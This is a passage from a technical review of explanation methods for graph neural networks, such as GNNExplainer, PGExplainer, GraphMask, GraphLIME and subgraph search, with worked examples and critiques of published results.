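Here p is the probability that the GNN under study assigns to the chosen class, and ℓ is the number of classes, so the first term is positive when p exceeds 1/ℓ. XGNN calculates F by completing the graph ten times from its current state, scoring each result in the same way and averaging the scores. R_rules is negative if the step duplicates an edge, exceeds a size limit or gives an atom more bonds than its valence allows. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. If the total reward is negative, XGNN undoes the step.

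Yuan and colleagues first tried XGNN on a GCN that could distinguish artificial graphs with cycles from those without, with 97.8% accuracy. Every graph XGNN generated for the "cyclic" class contained a cycle, and none of those for the "acyclic" class did. When XGNN was limited to three nodes, its best "cyclic" graph reached a probability of only 0.75, but no three-node graph scored higher.

The results for MUTAG are harder to interpret. For the mutagenic class, XGNN often generated carbon rings and nitro groups, which Yuan and colleagues considered consistent with chemistry. But compounds in both classes have nitro groups and aromatic rings. Chlorine was common in the graphs generated for the non-mutagenic class, yet when XGNN started from other atoms and was limited to five atoms in total, it also generated graphs with chlorine that the GCN classified as mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues suggested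 that such results expose the GCN's limitations, but these cases may just show how it behaves on fragments far smaller than the molecules in the dataset. XGNN enforced only one chemical rule, valence, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that the generated graphs may not be real compounds.

Discrete edges prevent a direct copy of the image technique, but gradient ascent is still possible. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) learns a probability for each edge instead of the edge itself. It uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick, a differentiable approximation to drawing 0s and 1s at random, so gradients can adjust the probabilities. Unlike XGNN, it doesn't need hand-written rules, as Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*.

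### Which graphs are nearby?

Another image technique explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. The best-known version, LIME, fits a linear model and uses its coefficients as the explanation. Similar inputs are easy to make from a photograph, for instance by greying out a few patches. Yuan and colleagues note in their survey that it is unclear which graphs should count as similar to a given graph, or which simple model would suit them.

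Three methods from 2020 define "similar inputs" differently. *GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues) uses the other nodes around the target. RelEx (Zhang and colleagues) uses pieces of the surrounding graph. PGM-Explainer (Vu and Thai) keeps the graph as it is and changes the features of some nodes.

The triangle with a tail from earlier, where node 1 had an output of 35 after two layers of summing, shows how much this choice matters.

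| Method | Similar inputs | Example for node 1 | Model fitted | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | Nodes within N steps, unaltered | Values 3, 2, 4, 8 paired with outputs 35, 86, 77, 81 | HSIC Lasso | Node features |
| RelEx | Connected subgraphs containing the target | Without node 4, the output is 27 | A GCN, followed by a mask | Edges and nodes |
| PGM-Explainer | The same graph with some features set to the average | With node 4's value set to 4.25, the output is 31.25 | Bayesian network | Nodes and how they depend on one another |

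GraphLIME's model, HSIC Lasso, selects features by comparing similarities. For each feature k it builds a table K_k showing how alike every pair of sampled nodes is in that feature. A table L shows how alike their predictions are. After centring and scaling the tables, it looks for non-negative weights β_k that minimise

½‖L − Σ_k β_k K_k‖² + ρ Σ_k β_k.

The first term rewards features whose similarities match those of the predictions. The second term, scaled by ρ, pushes most weights to zero, so only a few features remain. Unlike a linear model, this method can pick up a feature whose effect rises and then falls.

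However, GraphLIME never changes the target or its surroundings. It looks for patterns across nodes in different positions, and position can affect the output more than features do. In the example, node 2 has the smallest value but the largest output, because it has the most neighbours. GraphLIME also can't show that an edge mattered, and if all the nodes have the same features, it has no basis for selecting any feature. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (Toyokuni and Yamada, 2023) extends GraphLIME from features to nodes. According to *QGraphLIME* (2025), this version fits the model to predictions on altered graphs and selects connected groups of nodes and edges.

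RelEx samples subgraphs by working outwards from the target and including each edge it reaches with a fixed probability. Every sample is therefore connected, and nearby nodes appear in more samples than distant ones. RelEx fits a GCN to the original network's predictions on these samples. Since a GCN is itself hard to interpret, RelEx then learns a mask over the GCN's input. Yuan and colleagues object in their survey that this adds one approximation to another, when the mask could be learned directly on the original network. The objection is fair when the network's gradients are available, but RelEx needs only the network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues also used it on a model built from logical rules, which provided no gradients.

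One experiment compared RelEx with a saliency map on an artificial graph made of trees and grids. It scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct edge scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.435 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.567 |
| RelEx, soft mask | 0.547 |
| RelEx, nearly discrete mask | 0.587 |

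The saliency map's poor result is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that explainers for ordinary data don't transfer smoothly to graphs. Guessing would score 0.5, so none of the methods did well. The saliency map also used the gradient of the loss, which is negative for an edge that supports the prediction. Zhang and colleagues rescaled these gradients to run from 0 to 1 and don't mention reversing the sign or taking absolute values. If they did neither, the most supportive edges were ranked last. Reversing the ranking would raise the saliency map's score from 0.435 to 0.565, almost exactly GNNExplainer's score.

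PGM-Explainer picks nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes and records whether the prediction changes significantly. After hundreds or thousands of trials, it uses statistical tests to discard nodes that seem unrelated to the prediction. It then fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a probability for each combination of their values. In one of Vu and Thai's examples, the estimated probability that a node gets its predicted label is 47.2% with no information about its neighbours and 65.8% given the state of one of them.

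A Bayesian network, unlike a sum of separate scores, can represent neighbours that matter only together. Vu and Thai designed a dataset in which a node's role cannot be determined from any single neighbour. On it, PGM-Explainer identified the right nodes with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for an adaptation of SHAP, a general-purpose attribution method, and 61.2% for GNNExplainer. But if all nodes have the same features, as in BA-2Motifs, replacing a node's features with the average changes nothing, and the user has to choose another replacement. Whatever the replacement, every edge stays in place, so PGM-Explainer can identify an important neighbour but not the connection that made it important.

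## How a subgraph explanation differs from a heat map or an image region

The explainers described so far return scores for nodes or edges, lists of features, or a diagram of dependencies. Many methods designed for graphs instead return a subgraph, which is a set of nodes and edges that leaves out the rest of the graph. The closest equivalent for images is a region of the picture rather than a heat map. Part of the case against using image methods on graphs is therefore a comparison between scores and sets, and that comparison would have the same result for pixels.

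### Scores, regions and subgraphs

A heat map gives each pixel its own score, so the reader has to group the bright pixels into objects and guess whether those objects matter together or separately.

Region methods group the pixels first. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar-looking pixels, and highlights the patches with positive weights in its linear model. The learned masks of Dabkowski and Gal also mark a region, but by a different criterion: the network should recognise the object from the region alone and fail to recognise it without the region. Most subgraph explanations apply one or both halves of that criterion to nodes and edges.

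| Output | Claim | What the reader must add | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for every pixel | Changing this pixel slightly would change the output by this much | Which pixels belong together, and whether they matter jointly | The response has levelled off, or the map follows the photograph's outlines |
| Image region | The network keeps its prediction with this region alone, or loses it without the region | What the region depicts, and whether its shape, colour or texture matters | The patches cut across the real cause, or the filler adds evidence |
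| Subgraph | The same, for a set of nodes and edges | What the structure means in its field, and whether another subgraph would do as well | It omits a second cause, includes edges the network ignores, or relies on predictions for an unfamiliar graph |

An image region depends on how the image is divided. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that LIME's explanations for malaria images varied with the superpixel algorithm. Graphs largely avoid this problem because their nodes and edges, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds, come with the data. But a triangle of unlabelled nodes is harder to interpret than an image patch that shows a beak.

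Some predictions depend on a property of the whole input rather than on any one part. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a network that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No patch explains the label, because the tone is everywhere. Similarly, if a network classified BA-2Motifs graphs by counting edges, no particular part of the graph would be responsible, and any small subgraph would be a misleading explanation.

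A plain subgraph also has no positive or negative signs, so it doesn't show whether an edge outside it is irrelevant or counts against the prediction. He et al. show that GNNExplainer has this problem even though it produces scores, because it gives opposing edges a score of zero. For a network with two classes, they suggest also explaining the other class, which reveals the opposing edges.

### Either edge or both

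Suppose a network's output depends on two edges with weights a and b. If the network computes OR, the output is min(1, a + b), so either edge alone is enough for an output of 1. If it computes AND, the output is max(0, a + b − 1), so an output of 1 requires both edges. The input graph contains both edges, so a = b = 1 and the output is 1 in either case.

Integrated gradients average each edge's derivative along the line from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1. The output rises only along the first half of the line under OR and only along the second half under AND, so each edge's derivative averages ½ in both cases. Shapley values average an edge's contribution over all the orders in which the edges can join. The first edge to join contributes 1 under OR, the second contributes 1 under AND, and the other edge contributes 0 in each case. Each edge comes first in half the orders, so its Shapley value is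 also ½ under both functions.

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no edge, one edge, both edges | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Shapley values | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Plain gradient at a = b = 1 | 0 each | 1 each |
| Drop in output if one edge is deleted | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest subgraph that keeps the output | Either edge | Both edges |
| Smallest deletion that changes the output | Both edges | Either edge |
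| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

A reader can't tell from two scores of 0.5 whether deleting one edge would change the prediction. Plain gradients and single deletions do distinguish the two functions, but under OR they give both edges a score of 0, even though deleting both would reduce the output to 0.

The smallest sufficient subgraph has one edge under OR and two under AND. Under OR, the choice of edge is arbitrary, so a reader who sees only edge a may wrongly conclude that edge b is irrelevant or that the prediction depends on a. Also reporting the smallest deletion that changes the output would prevent this mistake.

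The last row of the table measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

f(both) − f(a alone) − f(b alone) + f(neither)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under OR, because either edge alone is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 under AND, because both are needed. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same difference between pairs of nodes to find groups that work together. In a larger graph, the difference depends on which other nodes are present, so an explainer has to average it. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes several indices that do this, including for groups of three or more.

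The numbers in the table would be the same if a and b were two patches of a photograph, and image classifiers do behave like this. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which three different regions each produce a confident "goldfinch" on their own. Shitole and colleagues divided 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 49 patches each and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence. Their widest search found only one such set for 79% of the photographs when sets could not overlap, and for 59% when they could share one patch. For photographs with more than one, they recommend describing the classifier as an OR of ANDs, in which any one set is enough but all of its patches are needed.

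According to the survey by Yuan and colleagues, image methods cannot capture interactions between nodes and edges, among other things. That is a fair criticism of heat maps, but not of methods that search for image regions.

Graphs do have one source of interaction that pixels lack. In a linear image model, each pixel adds its own term to the output, so no two pixels interact. A linear GNN still multiplies edge weights together, because a message that takes two steps needs both edges. In the two-layer example on the triangle with a tail, node 1's output contained the term a₁₂a₂₃x₃, so edge 2–3 adds 4 to the output only if edge 1–2 is present. These interactions follow the routes of the messages, so the graph shows where to look for them.

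### One subgraph, several rules

The same subgraph may be sufficient for a prediction under many different rules. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) study networks that select a subgraph and then predict from it alone. They prove that under ideal conditions, including perfect accuracy, the usual ways of training these networks favour the smallest subgraph that keeps the label.

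They then consider two rules, "the graph has at least one edge" and "every node has an edge". If a graph satisfies both, any one of its edges, with its two endpoints, also satisfies both. That edge is therefore a smallest explanation under either rule, so the reader can't tell from it which rule the network follows.

Explaining why a graph breaks the second rule is harder still. In a graph of three nodes where only the first two are connected, the third node is the reason the graph fails, and a reader would expect to see it highlighted. But each of the three nodes, cut out on its own, is a graph with an unconnected node, so the definition accepts any of them as an explanation.

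Azzolin and colleagues compare this with a stricter definition from logic, the prime implicant, which requires the label to stay the same however much of the original graph we add back to the explanation. In a triangle, one edge is still enough under the first rule. The second rule needs two edges, because with only one, adding the third node without its edges leaves that node unconnected. The stricter definition therefore gives the two rules different explanations, but these explanations are intractable to find in general and can be very large. For rules that depend only on whether some motif is present, the two definitions agree on graphs that contain the motif, so the simpler one is adequate for a network that detects a ring.

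A graph neural network may need only part of the motif that people expect it to use. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, trained a three-layer GCN on BA-Shapes and gave it parts of the planted houses. For nodes where the roof meets the walls, either the triangle or the square alone led to the correct label in nearly all cases, as did the whole house. An explainer that returned just the triangle would have found a sufficient subgraph, but it would lose points under the usual scoring for omitting the rest of the house.

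Himmelhuber and colleagues also checked whether the network made the same prediction when given only the subgraph cut from a list of edge scores. On BA-Shapes, 19% of GNNExplainer's subgraphs did not preserve the prediction. A drawing of a subgraph can therefore suggest that the subgraph is sufficient for the prediction when nobody has tested this. The test takes only one more run of the network.

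### Counting the candidates

A method that returns a subgraph has to choose from many candidates, and the number of candidates depends on the shape of the graph. The table compares graphs of 25 nodes, the size used in BA-2Motifs, with an image of 25 pixels.

| Input | Candidates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Path of 25 nodes | Connected sets of nodes | 325 |
| Star with 24 outer nodes | Connected sets of nodes | 16,777,240 |
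| Complete graph of 25 nodes | Connected sets of nodes | 33,554,431 |
| Image of 5 × 5 pixels | Rectangular windows | 225 |
| Image of 5 × 5 pixels | Connected regions of any shape | More than 16,000 |
| Image of 5 × 5 pixels | Any set of pixels | 33,554,431 |

On a path of 25 nodes, a connected set is an unbroken stretch determined by its two ends, so there are 25 × 26 / 2 = 325 connected sets. In a star with 25 nodes, the connected sets are the 2²⁴ sets that include the centre, plus each of the 24 outer nodes on its own. In a complete graph with 25 nodes, every pair of nodes has an edge, so all 2²⁵ − 1 non-empty sets are connected.

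There are far fewer rectangles, because the positions of four sides determine each one. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph contains about 635 million, and this count grows only with the square of the number of pixels.

The number of regions of any shape grows exponentially with the number of pixels, as the number of subgraphs can with the size of the graph. In the 5 × 5 image, the second and fourth rows and the middle pixel of the third form a connected region. Each of the other 14 pixels touches one of those two rows, so adding any selection of them keeps the region connected. This gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 regions, not counting those that lack some of the original 11 pixels.

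The search is therefore large for images as well as graphs. Image researchers make it manageable by using coarse pieces, and even those have to be few. The 49 patches used by Shitole and colleagues allow about 563 trillion combinations, so in one of their searches they considered only the ten patches that a heat map ranked highest. Still, any photograph can be divided into rectangles or patches along its pixel grid, whereas graphs have no general equivalent. Chemists can supply a list of functional groups for molecules, but no similar list comes with a bank's transfer records.

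Requiring subgraphs to be connected helps when the graph is sparse. Bui and colleagues note that the number of connected subgraphs is still exponential in the number of nodes but can be much smaller than the number of all subsets. Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee a short search, though. The path and the star in the table both have 24 edges, but the star's single hub creates millions of candidates.

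### Choosing nodes or choosing edges

A subgraph can be formed by choosing nodes or edges. A node-induced subgraph contains the chosen nodes and every edge between them. An edge-induced subgraph contains the chosen edges and their endpoints. For example, in a four-node cycle with a chord from node 1 to node 3, choosing all four nodes includes the chord, while choosing only the four cycle edges leaves it out.

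```
1 --- 2
|  \  |
4 --- 3
```

Choosing nodes 1, 2 and 3 selects the whole triangle. No choice of nodes gives the path 1–2–3 or the outer cycle without the chord. If a network's prediction depended on the cycle but not the chord, a node-induced explanation could not show that. This small graph has 29 connected edge-induced subgraphs, but only 10 connected node-induced subgraphs that contain an edge.

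The same limitation affects the BA-2Motifs dataset, where a house differs from a cycle only by a chord. *GRAPHSHAP* (2022) notes that SubgraphX, an explainer that searches for the highest-scoring subgraph, returns a set of nodes. If it picks the five nodes of a house, the explanation includes the chord whether or not the network used it.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) prefer edges for this reason in *EiG-Search*. They also define the "intuitiveness" of an explanation as the share of its separate pieces that contain an edge, and prove that edge-induced subgraphs never score lower than node-induced ones. The theorem is weak support for using edges, because an edge-induced subgraph cannot contain an isolated node and so always gets the top score. An isolated node can also be the right answer, like the unconnected third node in the example from Azzolin and colleagues, and no choice of edges can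 select it.

### One piece or several

Researchers disagree more about whether an explanation should be connected. Yuan and colleagues restricted SubgraphX to connected subgraphs because they consider disconnected nodes hard to understand. They also argue that motifs are the building blocks of many complex networks, such as those in biochemistry and ecology, and may determine how those networks function. *MotifExplainer* (2022) narrows the choice further, to recurring motifs, on the grounds that a search over all subgraphs ignores what experts know about a field.

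The most persuasive example is the nitro group in chemistry, which has properties that its nitrogen and oxygen atoms don't have separately. Chen, Xia and colleagues argue in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) that such a group contributes more to a prediction than the sum of its edges, which is the AND pattern. Their explainer therefore divides the graph into groups before scoring anything, but it forms the groups by counting nodes and edges, without running the network. Two networks that combined the edges in different ways would get the same groups, so the groups are an assumption about which edges work together rather than a discovery.

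Requiring an explanation to be a connected subgraph causes an obvious problem when the evidence is scattered across the graph. Lu and colleagues give the example of p-dinitrobenzene, a carbon ring with nitro groups on opposite sides. The smallest connected subgraph containing both groups has ten of the molecule's twelve non-hydrogen atoms, including four carbons that the network may have ignored.

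They regard both nitro groups as the true explanation even when the task is to detect at least one. This is another OR condition, so a single group is enough to keep the prediction. Including both is right if the explanation should list every cause, but unnecessary if it should be the smallest part that is enough to keep the prediction. Some disagreements about connectivity come from disagreements about which of these an explanation should provide.

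As a compromise, Bui and colleagues' explainer, MAGE, returns up to m connected pieces that don't overlap and contain at most M nodes in total. Each piece can support the prediction or count against it. MAGE values a disconnected set of nodes by adding the values of its connected pieces. This avoids running the network on disconnected graphs, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

That rule can credit the wrong nodes. Suppose A and B matter only together, and C connects them but has no effect on the network's output. When C is absent, the rule scores A and B separately and each gets zero, so the full effect appears only when C joins them into one piece. Shapley values computed with this rule therefore give each node a third of the credit, whereas ordinary Shapley values give A and B half each and C nothing.

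Sometimes the evidence for a prediction is a quantity. If a network flags any account with at least ten neighbours, and an account has fifteen, then any ten of its edges are enough to trigger the flag. There are 3,003 ways to choose those ten edges, and each forms a connected subgraph. None of these subgraphs is a better explanation than the others, so stating that the account has at least ten neighbours would be clearer than drawing any of them.

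Missing connections are even harder to show, because a subgraph has no element that stands for a missing edge. An image region, by contrast, can include empty space, such as the gap in a broken ring. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), the explainer fixes its mask at zero wherever the original graph has no edge. In GRAPHSHAP's tests, neither GNNExplainer nor SubgraphX could assign importance to absent edges. Gradients have an advantage here because the derivative with respect to a zero entry in the adjacency matrix estimates the effect of adding that edge.

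### Reading a subgraph

Most people can see whether a heat map covers the bird in a photograph, but they can't check a subgraph in the same way because the positions of its nodes on the page usually mean nothing. A different layout can make the same subgraph look unfamiliar. In *Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks*, BK, Ganesan and colleagues (2021) write from their experience with industrial applications that subgraph explanations are "usually hard for end users to understand". They add that even developers struggle to decide what counts as an acceptable explanation.

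An explanation that is easy to check can still mislead, since the 2018 sanity checks showed that convincing heat maps could reflect the photograph more than the network. A better test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the network will do. Shitole and colleagues ran such a test with 100 participants, who saw two partly covered versions of a photograph and chose the one they thought the network would classify more confidently. Some participants also had a diagram showing several sufficient regions and how much confidence fell when a patch was missing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that these diagrams raised average accuracy from 57% to 86%, while two kinds of heat map did not significantly improve on having no explanation. Showing alternatives and combinations can therefore help people a great deal, at least with images.

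Studies of graph explanations have mostly collected people's opinions. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of ten people who judged subgraphs from Cora, a citation network of scientific papers. Participants were more willing to accept a subgraph if the GNN made nearly the same prediction from it as from the full graph. Among these subgraphs, acceptance was higher if removing a part changed the prediction strongly. But each drawing came with a bar chart of the predicted probabilities, so participants could have judged the subgraphs by comparing the charts, without understanding much of the subgraphs themselves.

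Liu and colleagues used only small subgraphs without cycles, to avoid circular explanations in which Alice is a database researcher because she cites Bob, and Bob is one because he cites Alice. That restriction may suit citation graphs, but it could make explanations useless elsewhere, because it would exclude every ring in a molecule and every house in BA-Shapes.

In *GnnXemplar*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) showed 60 participants the same explanations as subgraph drawings and as written rules. The explanations described how a network recognises a whole class, not why it made one prediction. Participants preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. For one question, the researchers chose a small, simple subgraph, and the preference for text, 36 to 24, was not statistically significant. They took this as evidence that participants were not simply biased towards text. This evidence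 is weak, because another question produced a nearly identical split, 38 to 22, that was significant.

Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, asked 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to rate explanations from 1 to 5. GNNExplainer's subgraphs and feature scores averaged 3.3 for understandability, while narratives that a language model wrote from the same material averaged 4.3. The narratives also scored higher as a way to communicate predictions to others, at 3.8 against 2.8. The difference in trust, 3.8 for the narratives against 3.3, was not significant.

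These ratings don't establish that readers of the narratives understood the network better. In one example, the GNN predicted a high salary for a basketball player, and GNNExplainer marked his position as important. The narrative included the claim that players in this position are known for their versatility and often earn more. Nothing in GNNExplainer's output supported that reason. A reader who finds a bare subgraph hard to interpret may welcome such an addition, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge and may be unrelated to how the GNN made its prediction.

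## Learning which edges to keep

An explainer can avoid searching every possible subgraph by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusting all the weights together by gradient descent. Ying and colleagues brought this approach to graphs in 2019 with GNNExplainer, and PGExplainer and GraphMask followed in 2020. GNNExplainer uses gradients with respect to the adjacency matrix to train a mask instead of reporting them directly, although Ying and colleagues called gradient-based methods "not suitable" for explaining predictions on graphs.

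### From a subgraph to a mask

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph S, including its node features, that shares the most information with the prediction Y:

MI(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

MI is mutual information, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. H(Y) is constant because the network is already trained. The goal is therefore to find a subgraph, within a size limit, that gives the network's prediction the lowest entropy.

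To make this search manageable, GNNExplainer keeps or drops each edge independently, with a separate probability for each. It then looks for the probabilities that give the lowest average entropy over the resulting random subgraphs. Computing that average would take too many runs, so GNNExplainer runs the network once on the average graph, in which each edge's weight is its probability. Ying and colleagues justify this step with Jensen's inequality, assuming convexity, and call the result an upper bound. For a convex function it is a lower bound, and minimising a lower bound doesn't guarantee a low average. They also acknowledge that neural networks aren't convex, so the main support for the step is that it often works in practice.

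Entropy has another drawback as an objective: it is low whenever the network is confident, even if it is confident in a different class. The version that GNNExplainer optimises uses cross-entropy instead, which is low only when the network favours the class y that needs explaining:

min over M of −log P(Y = y | G = A ⊙ σ(M), X)

A is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph, and M holds one adjustable number per edge. The sigmoid function σ converts these numbers to weights between 0 and 1, which form the mask. Two penalties shape the mask. The size penalty is the sum of the weights, multiplied by 0.005 in the original experiments. The entropy penalty is highest for a weight of ½ and zero for weights of 0 and 1, so it favours a nearly discrete mask.

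In the earlier example, a target node sums the features of its three neighbours, which are +1, +1 and −1. Suppose the network converts the sum z into a probability p = σ(z). With all three weights at ½, z is 0.5 and p is 0.62. As a neighbour's weight rises, the loss falls at a rate of (1 − p) times that neighbour's feature, so gradient descent raises the first two weights and lowers the third. The weights end near 1, 1 and 0, where p is 0.88. The full graph gives 0.73, so the mask has strengthened the prediction instead of reproducing it.

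After 100 to 300 rounds of gradient descent, Ying and colleagues removed edges with weights below a threshold. They set a target size for the subgraph, using the size of the planted motif for artificial data and 10 for real data, and chose the highest threshold that left a subgraph at least that large. They then kept the connected piece containing the target node. The size of the final subgraph therefore depends largely on the target size the user chooses.

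GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. It replaces a masked feature with values sampled from the data, because zero may be a meaningful value. It shrinks the weights of masked edges towards zero without sampling replacements.

### One predictor for every edge

GNNExplainer has to train a new mask for each prediction. PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, instead trains one small neural network to score any edge (i, j) from the GNN's final representations of its two endpoints:

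ω_ij = MLP([z_i; z_j])

Here MLP is the small network, and z_i and z_j are the two representations. When the GNN labels nodes, the MLP also receives the target node's representation, because an edge may matter for one node and not for another. Luo and colleagues train the MLP on many predictions at once, so that the GNN's output on each masked graph stays close to its original output. Once trained, PGExplainer can score the edges of a new graph in one pass. In their tests, it ran up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, not counting the time to train the MLP.

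Sharing one predictor also changes the explanations. If a molecule has two nitro groups in equivalent positions, the GNN gives their atoms identical representations, so PGExplainer must score both groups alike. GNNExplainer can keep one group and drop the other if one is enough for the prediction. In Luo and colleagues' example molecule, PGExplainer highlighted both nitro groups, while GNNExplainer highlighted the carbon rings and part of one nitro group.

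PGExplainer trains on nearly discrete samples of the graph. An ordinary coin flip would block the gradient, because a tiny change in an edge's probability usually leaves the outcome unchanged and occasionally reverses it. PGExplainer avoids this by drawing a random number ε between 0 and 1 and computing the edge's weight from it:

e_ij = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω_ij) / τ)

The randomness comes entirely from ε, which doesn't depend on ω_ij. For any given ε, the weight is a smooth function of ω_ij, so gradients can pass through it. The temperature τ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. The table uses ω_ij = log 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8.

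| Random number ε | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.0003 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.995 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 1.000 |

The expression inside the brackets is positive when ε exceeds 0.2, which happens in 80% of draws. At a low temperature, the weight is therefore close to 1 in about 80% of draws and close to 0 in the rest, like the coin flip it replaces. But low temperatures weaken the gradient in most draws. For ε = 0.1, the derivative of the weight with respect to ω_ij is 0.21 at τ = 1 and only 0.003 at τ = 0.1. The sampled weights never reach exactly 0 or 1, so they reduce the risk of introduced evidence but don't remove it.

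### A gate for every layer

GraphMask comes from work on language by Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*. It gives each edge a separate gate in every layer, so it can show that a connection matters in the first layer but not in the second. If the gate z is 0, a learned vector b replaces the edge's message m:

m̃ = z · m + (1 − z) · b

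Deleting messages would change how many a node receives, which can destabilise a network even if the content of those messages is irrelevant. Every edge in a layer shares the same replacement b, so b carries no information about a particular edge.

GraphMask's gates can also be exactly 0 or 1. It uses a similar sampling trick to PGExplainer, but stretches the range of the samples slightly, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, for example, a sample of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is then set to 0. A closed gate blocks the message completely, while a small weight in GNNExplainer lets some of it through. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the network's output within a set tolerance of the original.

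Schlichtkrull and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call hindsight bias. An explainer that optimises a mask for one known prediction may find a small subgraph that produces the same prediction, even though the network relied on more of the graph. They showed this with star-shaped graphs of 6 to 12 coloured edges. The task was to predict whether edges of one colour outnumbered those of another, which requires counting every edge of both colours. But when the answer is "yes", an explainer can remove every edge except one of the first colour and the answer will still be "yes".

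| Method | Relevant edges found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient subset | 16.7% | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.8% | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, optimised separately for each graph | 26.2% | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.5% | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained across graphs | 100% | 99.4 |

The F1 score combines the share of relevant edges found with the share of highlighted edges that are relevant. GNNExplainer's subgraphs are sufficient to preserve the prediction, but its low F1 score shows that they don't accurately identify everything the network used. Integrated gradients, a method from image work, scored far higher.

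GraphMask has two safeguards against hindsight bias. It learns one gate predictor from many graphs, and this predictor uses only information available at the layer being gated. PGExplainer has only the first safeguard, because it scores edges from the GNN's final representations.

The advantage of integrated gradients did not extend to a three-layer network that answered questions from several documents. Removing all edges in the bottom layer reduced this network's accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. GraphMask placed about half of the edges it kept in the bottom layer. Integrated gradients assigned that layer only 11.3% of their total score, and GNNExplainer assigned it 4.3%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that integrated gradients underestimate information that travels through many edges, because partly present edges in upper layers weaken the gradients that reach lower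 ones.

### The gradients behind the mask

He and colleagues asked what GNNExplainer's gradient descent actually finds. They began with a GNN that has one linear layer, sums its messages and chooses between two classes. In such a network each neighbour u adds its own term to the output z, so keeping the positive terms and dropping the negative ones gives the predicted class its highest probability. They prove that mutual information is greatest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges for which

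(∂z/∂x_u) · x_u > 0.

This product is also the edge gradient, so the ideal mask in this case depends only on the gradient's sign, as in the three-neighbour example, where the weights are 1, 1 and 0.

Their second result covers deeper networks but considers one edge at a time. If the edge gradient stays positive as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1, the output rises throughout, so the best weight is 1; if it stays negative, the best weight is 0. The size penalty adds a constant pull towards 0. The entropy penalty has no effect on average at the usual starting point of ½, then accelerates the weight in whichever direction it first moves.

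To test this, He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with a baseline they call Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient is above a small threshold and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional.

The first task, called negative evidence, used graphs of 2,000 nodes, 10 of them red and 10 blue. A one-layer linear network had to decide whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. He and colleagues switched off GNNExplainer's entropy penalty and reduced its size penalty to 0.001, which brought the experiment close to the conditions of their theory. The average similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.998. Subtracting GNNExplainer's mask for the opposite class from its original mask nearly recovered the signed edge gradients, with a similarity of 0.974.

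In the second, harder task, a four-layer network with ReLU units had to predict how many steps separated a node from the nearest infected one. With default settings, GNNExplainer produced masks whose similarity to Positive Gradients was 0.85. A mask that keeps every edge can reach the same similarity, which makes this result less impressive. If a share s of the edges have positive gradients, the similarity of the full mask is √s, which is 0.85 when s is 72%. He and colleagues included full and random masks as comparisons.

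The negative-evidence result seems to conflict with the star-graph result, where GNNExplainer found only a sixth of the relevant edges in a similar counting task. The size penalty probably explains much of the difference. In the example with three neighbours, the loss pulls a helpful edge's weight upwards with strength 1 − p, so a penalty of 0.005 outweighs it once p exceeds 0.995. The network for the star graphs had nonlinear layers and may have reached that certainty from a single edge, and the penalty would then have removed the others.

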